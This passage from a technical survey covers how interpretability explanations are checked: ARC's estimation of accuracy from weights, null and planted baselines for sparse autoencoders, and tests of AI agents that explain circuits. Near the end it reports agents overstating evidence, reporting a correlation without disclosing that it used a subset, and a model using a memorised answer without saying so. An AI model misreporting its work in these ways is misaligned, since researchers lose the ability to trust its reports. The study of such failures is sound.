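Without the context variable $c$, the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. Because $c$ is chosen at random, the estimator has to work out the average over $x$ for that $c$, and a table of answers for every possible $c$ would be too long.

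Matching sampling on every network would be a modest achievement, but ARC expects that an estimator able to do so would do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find this, while someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, using about 3 million runs in total. This is the best reply to the objection that one could just run the model. But the estimate is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

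### A 10-parameter network that ARC can explain

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time, trained to find the position of the second-largest number. The network updates a list of hidden neurons $h$ with each number $x_t$, then turns the final list into one score per position:

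$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The smallest network in the case study has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so its task is to point to the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

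On the input $(3,1)$, the hidden neurons have values $(3,0)$ after the first number and $(0,2)$ after the second. The scores are $-2$ and $2$, so the network outputs the second position, which holds the 1. In general, the scores are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, which shows without any testing that the accuracy is 100%.

The trained network is almost the same. Its two scores differ by $\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, where the right answer changes, and in those regions the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

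That small difference is the only source of error. It tilts the network's boundary away from the true one by about half of $1/2048$ radians in each of the two regions. The inputs follow bell curves that spread equally in every direction, so the share of wrong answers is the share of the full circle between the two boundaries:

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

The derived error rate is very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close, while the deduction took a few operations.

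ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences an explanation relies on and whatever remains unexplained. The signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, contribute 14 bits. Which coefficient is larger in four regions adds 4 bits, and the near-equality in the other two adds 11 bits each. ARC thinks the total, about 40 bits, plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training put into the network, and so counts the network as fully understood.

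The method doesn't extend far, because it checks the regions one by one and their number grows exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

### Where the explanations stop

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of regions it had to check. ARC's estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and it thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though less clearly than the smaller one.

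A third network has 16 hidden neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3% on sequences of ten numbers. ARC can explain several of its neurons:

- Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest (or zero, if all of them are negative).
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero.
- Neurons 1, 6 and 7 compare the latest number with other maxima. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, while neurons 6 and 1 leave out the second-latest and third-latest number respectively.

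After the sequence 3, 8, 5, for example, neuron 2 holds 8 and neuron 4 holds 0. Neuron 7 holds $8-5=3$. Neuron 6 leaves out the 8, so it holds $5-5=0$. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. This shows how a network could do the task, but not how the trained one does it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of its neurons to those in the network it built. The descriptions above are also approximate, and their errors grow for more complex neurons. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, and considers the explanation incomplete.

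ARC has invited others to find a method for this network that matches sampling. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change the accuracy.

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments on the post. One closely fitted four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network gets everything right if all but the two largest inputs are set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurts its performance. The second reader was then asked for an accuracy estimate, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader began to describe the network as a set of linear maps, one for each pair of positions the two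 largest numbers can occupy. This is closer to a deduction, but it still doesn't give the accuracy.

### Larger networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

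The method works one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, which can be calculated without samples. Multiplying these averages by the next layer's weights and summing gives the average input to each neuron there, and the process repeats until the output. The result is only approximate, because the neurons are correlated and later inputs don't follow exact bell curves. The method therefore also tracks *cumulants*, statistics that include the mean, the covariance, and measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more compute.

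For a fixed depth and a small enough error, they prove that their best method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, since nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

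The advantage was larger for rare events. With about the same number of operations as $N$ samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. $N$ samples would usually include no such event.

Depth is a serious weakness of this method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the output's variance, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ the width and $K$ the highest order of cumulant tracked. For $K=3$ and a fixed width, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 512.

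In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC accepts that its methods break down as depth grows, but strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling. So far, the evidence from deep networks favours sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey compiled with help from a language model, covers the first main round, on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Among entries with published methods, variants of sampling did best. Tracking only means and covariances gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The methods behind the top entries are unpublished, so it is unclear whether any of them was mechanistic.

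### Why trained networks are harder

In a random network, departures from a bell curve are small and the simplest ones matter most. Training can make a few complicated ones important, and a method that tracks only the simple ones will miss them. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice that lists which departures to track and is updated at every training step. It conjectures that a program running alongside training could produce this advice in about the time the training takes. The 2026 overview says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way, and calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag".

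Results on small trained language models are mixed. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments that estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would favour one particular token. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on internals split the final activations from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, so that $n$ runs gave $n^2$ artificial ones. It beat plain sampling but lost to *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token and then corrects for that bias. As with uplift, the result depends on the baseline, and an explanation that beats only plain sampling may be no use to someone who has a better sampling method.

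### Independence from units, and its price

This check depends less on the choice of units than any other. The model's accuracy depends only on its inputs and outputs, and the compute is measured in operations, so neither changes with how the network is divided. The explanation can also be built from any suitable parts. ARC explained the 10-parameter network using regions of the input plane and the 432-parameter one using neurons.

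Omissions are also hard to hide, because an estimate of the whole model's accuracy has to account for every layer or make assumptions about the unexplained ones. ARC could be right about all five neurons in the 432-parameter network and still fail to estimate the network's accuracy. Needlessly complicated units can be detected because they add operations or bits.

The check can't distinguish between rival explanations that give the same accuracy. All 12 placements of the XOR algorithm from the earlier section imply that the network is always right, though they differ in which neuron does what.

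The need for a complete explanation also limits the check to small models. Researchers can usefully test a claim about one attention head in a large language model without knowing anything about the rest, but they can't deduce the model's accuracy from that claim. Current methods can't handle even the 432-parameter network, which has about as many weights as a single neuron in a small language model has connections.

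Deducing the accuracy also requires a precise description of the inputs, which is easy to give for random numbers but not for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC's overview proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still deducing the model's behaviour from its weights, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the data that way. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

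## Testing the checks on random networks and planted mechanisms

Researchers can measure a check's error rates by giving it explanations they know are wrong and counting how many it rejects, then giving it explanations they know are right and counting how many it accepts. They need both counts, because a check that rejects everything would catch every wrong explanation but also reject every right one.

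A check's error rates matter more when machines produce the explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check rejects 90% of wrong explanations and accepts 80% of right ones, and that an automated system produces 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are right. The check passes 80 right explanations and 90 wrong ones, so more than half of those that pass are wrong.

Wrong explanations are easy to produce with a null model, a random or untrained stand-in that a sound check should score badly. Correct explanations are harder to produce because someone must first build the mechanism into the network.

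### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the usual labelling pipeline on networks with random weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
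- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then judged, from the label alone, whether the latent fires on marked tokens in other passages. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models.

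A random network can score well because its activations still carry information about which word it read. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the list, so an SAE can still find the list. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A label naming the word would be true, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

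Variance explained was no better at separating the trained models from the random ones. Loss recovered doesn't help either, because a random network predicts so badly that its loss is poor with or without the SAE. The entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires did separate them. This entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires only on "papers" and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random ones it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

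High entropy alone doesn't show that a unit is good, since the control had high entropy throughout. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and it would also give a low score to a latent that correctly detects a single word. They claim only that average label scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

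### Random parts inside the SAE

Another kind of null keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines and trained everything that they had not fixed:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The latents' output directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs trigger a latent stay random. Training adjusts only the firing threshold and the output directions.
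- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The output directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Label scoring works much as before. *Sparse probing* tests how well a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, can be predicted from the single most informative latent, and guessing scores 0.5. *Causal editing* copies some latents' values from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended change works and how well the other facts are preserved. The table gives the main results, from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

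| Measure | Trained SAE | Best frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing is itself an intervention test, so intervening on a network doesn't automatically protect a check from badly chosen units.

These headline numbers make the frozen SAEs look somewhat better than they are, because the best baseline differs for each measure. The Frozen Decoder that reached 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder that reached 0.73 on editing scored 0.66 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons, each with three random seeds, across three layers of two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. On editing, none of the six comparisons with the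 Soft-Frozen Decoder showed a significant difference, while 20 of the other 24 did.

An edit that changes nothing can get an editing score of about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts alone. In two of the three layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so matching them there shows little. The comparison is informative only in the middle layer of Gemma, where the Soft-Frozen Decoder kept up with the trained SAEs and the other baselines scored lower, between 0.40 and 0.64.

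It is debatable whether the Soft-Frozen Decoder counts as a wrong decomposition. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting vectors. That is true for close matches, but partial matches are easy. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with typically about 0.02 for unrelated directions in this model. The baseline may therefore have learned a good deal. The result survives in a weaker form when the limit is tightened to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31 parts of a real feature. The editing score then falls from 0.73 to 0.68 and the variance explained from 0.79 to 0.69.

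Using frozen output directions to test label scores has a similar problem, because a label score depends only on when a latent fires, and the encoder that determines this was trained normally. The Frozen Encoder is the harder test, and about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

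### Shuffled and random SAEs in a standard benchmark

A simpler way to make wrong units is to damage a good SAE. Chanin (2026) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, the standard suite for scoring SAEs. One damaged SAE had its output directions shuffled, so each latent fired exactly as before but wrote another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold set so that the usual number of latents fired.

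The audit covered six scores. Three were label scoring and two versions of sparse probing, one on a few datasets and the other, called sae-probes, on 113. The other three, causal editing, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), intervene on latents. SCR trains a classifier that confuses, for example, profession with gender, ablates the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP ablates the latents tied to one profession and measures whether a classifier for that profession degrades more than classifiers for other professions.

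Shuffling did not change the three scores that are measured without intervening on the network. Sae-probes, for instance, gave 0.881 before and after. The scores that are measured by intervening fell sharply, with causal editing dropping from 0.70 to 0.29. This is expected, because the shuffled SAE is wrong only about how its latents affect the rest of the network. All six scores fell for the random SAE, but probing still gave about 0.74. A reader who didn't know that a random SAE can score this high might take that result as a sign of a weak but meaningful SAE.

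A score can reject both of these SAEs and still not be useful. SCR and TPP both rejected them, but Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score. When the benchmark ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as though training made it worse. TPP also varied by 16% to 39% between random seeds when it ablated few latents. Sae-probes was the most reliable score in the audit, varying by about 0.2%, but it can't detect the shuffle. Causal editing comes closest to being both reliable and able to reject damaged SAEs. Its main score varied by 0.2% between seeds and was one of only seven out of 34 metrics that could distinguish closely similar SAEs with any confidence. It rejected both damaged SAEs but still accepts the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

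### Scoring image SAEs against human annotations

Images allow a different test because people have annotated large sets of them with concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models and used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. To compute their *MATCHScore*, they searched for up to three latents for each attribute that together fire on the images with that attribute. Allowing several latents matters because an SAE may split "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and one for bellies.

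Their *TAPAScore* then tests the match by using an image editor to change one attribute, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and measuring whether the latents for "striped" switch on and those for "solid" switch off. Like CHIVE, it edits the input and compares the response with a prediction.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Both of their scores dropped clearly, TAPAScore to nearly zero. Three existing metrics did worse:

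- MS, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly changed.
- FMS, which tests how well latents predict annotated attributes, separated trained from untrained SAEs on the scenes but not on the birds.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close in the SAE, rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

Some caution is due because the researchers proposed the winning scores and chose the test. MS and FMS were also designed to describe single latents, but the comparison averaged them over a whole SAE.

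The MATCHScore of an untrained SAE rises with its dictionary size, because more latents give more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score at each size. Even so, for one SAE design on the bird images, matches improved as the dictionary grew while TAPAScore fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had latents that correlated with an attribute in the annotated photographs but didn't respond when the attribute changed.

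### Planting the features

Null models measure only how well a check rejects wrong explanations. Measuring how well it accepts correct ones requires cases with a known answer, and the simplest are artificial activations generated without a network. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at once, so it could have matched the planted features one for one.

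When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of those three found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the features from this data. When some features were far more common than others, as in language, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

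In this setup, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by finding those and approximating the rest. Variance explained can't distinguish an SAE that found 43% of the right units from one that found 7%.

Chanin used a more elaborate set of 16,384 planted features, some arranged in trees where a child feature can fire only when its parent does. He scored 35 SAEs and compared the scores with how closely each SAE matched the true features. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features they had room to learn. However, its single-feature version gave almost every SAE over 99%, even though their true match varied from 0.56 to 0.79. At their usual settings, TPP had a correlation of about zero and SCR reached 0.65, but SCR's correlation was −0.64 when it ablated 500 latents.

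He also included a perfect SAE, whose latents are the true features. SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so SCR fails the acceptance test. This test doesn't apply to label scoring or causal editing, because a random direction has no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit.

### Planting a circuit

Planted features test a list of units but not a claim about how the units work together. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, tests such claims by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. One example is the program behind the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x":

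1. The first MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else.
2. An attention head gives equal weight to every position up to the current one and averages those ones and zeros.
3. The output layer reads off the average.

For the input "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, so the model's makers know which head, MLP and connections the program uses.

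InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, plants circuits by training. Its makers assign each variable of a known algorithm to particular parts of an ordinary transformer, then train it with interchange interventions. This teaches the model to change its output as the algorithm predicts when the value of an assigned part is swapped, and to keep its output the same when the swapped part is unassigned. One of the models performs a version of Wang and colleagues' name task.

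When the true circuit is known, a search method can be scored by counting the connections it gets right and wrong. Suppose a network has 100 connections, the circuit uses 10, and the method returns 12, of which 9 are right. It has found 90% of the true connections and wrongly included 3 of the other 90, or about 3%. If the method ranks the connections, an AUROC can score the whole ranking. These scores are only as reliable as the list of true connections, as Miller and colleagues found when they changed how they ablated the connection that carries positions.

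Researchers can use the same networks to test a check by introducing chosen faults into the true explanation. They can leave out the averaging head, falsely say that it finds the maximum, or make the units needlessly complicated by rewriting two variables as their sum and difference. The tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* accepted circuits that researchers had built in, but this result doesn't show how often those tests reject explanations with each of these faults.

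### How far planted networks resemble language models

The most important difference here between compiled and trained networks is that a compiled network gives every variable its own directions, so there is no superposition and the right units are easy to find. InterpBench's trained weights are more realistic, but its training penalises any influence from parts outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' name circuit, which nobody planted, has heads that work against the answer, and trained language models often contain components that take over when others fail.

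Success on planted cases may not carry over, even when the artificial data are designed to be realistic. TopK's near-perfect recovery fell to 43% once features varied in frequency. On activations from Gemma, frozen versions of TopK did about as well as fully trained ones, as with the other designs. SCR's correlation with true quality went from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed settings such as how often the planted features fire.

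Pando's fine-tuned models are natural networks, but the correct answer is known only for the planted rule. The units in which the models had learned to represent everything else remain unknown.

A check's failure on a planted case is more informative than its success. If it misses a wrong circuit in a network without superposition, it is unlikely to do better in a network with superposition, but if it succeeds, that may be only because the network is so clean.

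### Measured rejection of wrong units

Each table cell gives the score for the wrong units, with the trained SAE's score in brackets where there is one. A check has rejected the wrong units if their score is much lower than the SAE's. Scores can be compared within a cell but not down a column. A dash means that none of the studies described so far ran that test.

| Check | SAE with random weights | SAE with shuffled output directions | SAEs with frozen random parts | SAE or map on an untrained network |
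|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label scoring | 0.69 (0.79) | 0.79 (0.79) | Best 0.87 (0.90) | Similar to trained on larger models |
| Sparse probing | 0.74 (0.86) | 0.86 (0.86) | Rejected in 21 of 30 comparisons | – |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | 0.75 (0.88) | 0.88 (0.88) | – | – |
| Variance explained | – | – | Rejected in 30 of 30, best 0.79 (0.85) | Similar to trained |
| Causal editing | 0.29 (0.70) | 0.29 (0.70) | Rejected in 20 of 30 | – |
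| SCR | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.00 (0.21) | – | – |
| TPP | 0.00 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.05) | – | – |
| MATCHScore (images) | Clearly lower | – | – | – |
| TAPAScore (images) | Near zero | – | – | – |
| Interchange accuracy with a flexible map | – | – | – | 100%, but no good map on new names |
| Predicting behaviour | – | – | – | – |
| Causal scrubbing | – | – | – | – |
| Description length | – | – | – | – |
| Accuracy derived from structure | – | – | – | – |

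## AI agents as authors and testers of claims, and what checking costs at scale

Researchers ran the checks behind those rejection rates themselves. In automated work, a language model may write the claim, design the test, run it and judge the result. Several studies from 2026 measured how well agents do these jobs. Their costs help show which checks could scale to millions of claims.

### Comparing agents with published explanations

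One way to test an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare the two explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, published in March 2026, does this for six circuits, including the name circuit in GPT-2 small and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The researchers told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 which heads and MLPs belong to each circuit and asked it what each component does.

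For each component, the agent starts from ready-made results, writes several hypotheses, and runs experiments to decide between them. It can read attention patterns, patch activations, and see which output tokens a component makes more likely. For one head in the name circuit, it wrote a new sentence about a company and a client to test whether the head responds only to people. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

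The agent did fairly well, although it rarely matched the experts completely. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered in one pass without running experiments, did about as well. The agent's experiments may have added little, but a score based on final answers couldn't show an improvement in the research behind them.

The published explanations are also sometimes inaccurate, so an agent graded against them can lose marks for describing a head correctly. Earlier work called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but across 150 passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, researchers had described a group of heads as fetching the correct object, but one of them attended most to that object in only 17% of 500 examples.

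### A model that had memorised the circuit

An agent can also match the published explanation because the paper was in its training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles, including all three Name Movers. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Claude effectively knew the answers, but this was easy to miss. It never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task. Its explanations were imperfect, and most used different terms from the original paper. On the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published result, then guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example sentence. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, so an agent has a good chance of guessing the right roles from the task alone.

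To find out how much the agent relied on its evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}.$$

The scores fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7. An agent that recited the circuit from memory would have kept its score even at $\alpha=1$, where nothing of the original result is left, so memory alone can't explain the scores.

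Below that level the scores barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose an experiment shows that a head gives the right name a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha=0.5$, the right name keeps about 0.45, and some random token gets another 0.45. The random token changes from prompt to prompt while the right name recurs, so an agent could still work out the pattern. An agent that remembered the circuit could also fill in whatever the noise had hidden. The test also doesn't rule out an agent that uses the evidence only to match its remembered roles to heads.

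### Swapping the weights of two heads

The researchers also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what it writes. The researchers swap each set separately, run the model on 40 examples of the task, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move. The distance between two heads is

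$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change and grows as they move apart.

These distances show whether a proposed grouping of heads makes sense. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its *silhouette score* is

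$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

In a made-up example, a Name Mover that is 0.1 from the other Name Movers and 0.4 from the nearest other group scores 0.75. If an agent put it in that other group instead, $a$ would be 0.4 and $b$ would be 0.1, for a score of $-0.75$. The table gives the average over all heads for five of the six circuits. The agent's results come from 15 groupings of each circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-pass system, average |
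|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings beat random ones on every circuit, which is the main evidence that the test measures something real. The agent's average is also above random but mostly well below the experts'. On four of the circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to match the experts' more closely. On the Pythia name circuit, there was almost no relation (rank correlation 0.03).

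An expert's grouping isn't necessarily the best one. The experts' groups for coloured objects scored only 0.02, no better than the agent's, and the best grouping of the acronym heads scored nearly twice as high as the experts'. But the acronym circuit has only eight heads, and the best of 15 attempts will usually look better than a typical one.

The swap test checks only which heads belong together. If an agent put the three Name Movers in one group but said that they copy colours, the score would be the same as if it had described them correctly. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look alike whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. The test also assumes that heads are the right units.

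### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 of InterpBench's planted circuits to avoid memorised answers. It leaves out the two name circuits. The circuits are small, with 163 components in total, and the program behind each one shows what every component does. The agent gets the circuit and five examples of its inputs and outputs, but no description of the task.

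The agent HYVE studies one component at a time. It records what the component does on some inputs, proposes a role for it, then designs an intervention and writes the code to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five general roles and describes both what the component does in this circuit and what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed well with those of human raters.

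The table gives the results for four underlying models. Two people rated the soundness of the test plans for 17 of the components on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model running HYVE | Role correct | Description score | Task correct | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans | Fee per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | $1.76 |
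| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | self-hosted |

The best role accuracy is 79%, but 72 of the 163 components share one role, so an agent that always chose that role would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are a better guide to how much the agents understood, and none is above 0.6.

Most problems arose after the agents had formed a hypothesis. For the three commercial models, the hypothesis almost always followed from what the agent had observed. The agents' tests were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the most sound tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code ran reliably, but its tests often missed part of the claim.

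One such test involved the small transformer that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An agent claimed that the averaging head attends mainly to positions with an "x", but the head attends equally to every position. To test the claim, the agent planned to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the effect changed with the share of "x". That would show that the head matters, but the head would matter whether it attended mainly to the "x" positions or equally to all of them.

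When Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage, so that HYVE kept its initial hypothesis, the share of tasks it identified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents can therefore get many answers right without testing them. On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, a general coding agent, got as many tasks right as HYVE. It ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them, relied on observation alone on 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the network on the other four.

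The ranking of the models changed on a natural circuit. Khan and colleagues gave HYVE ten components that seem to be involved when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, deliberately including some that look important but have little effect. Claude described eight of the ten correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. In a more successful case, an agent first claimed that one head carries the third number to the end of the sum. Removing the head changed nothing, so the agent proposed that the head was a backup. When the agent removed two other heads as well, accuracy dropped, as expected if the first head was a backup. This is only one circuit, but it contains redundancy, which planted circuits mostly lack.

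### Agents that review research

An agent can also check research that someone else has finished. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, which reads a project's report and reruns its code. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new models or data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. One human expert reviewed each project with the same checklist.

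MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 faults the experts found and flagged 51 that they had missed. In one project, an agent claimed that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit for the name task, although the circuit alone scored −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72. When Bai and colleagues stopped MechEvalAgent from running code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%.

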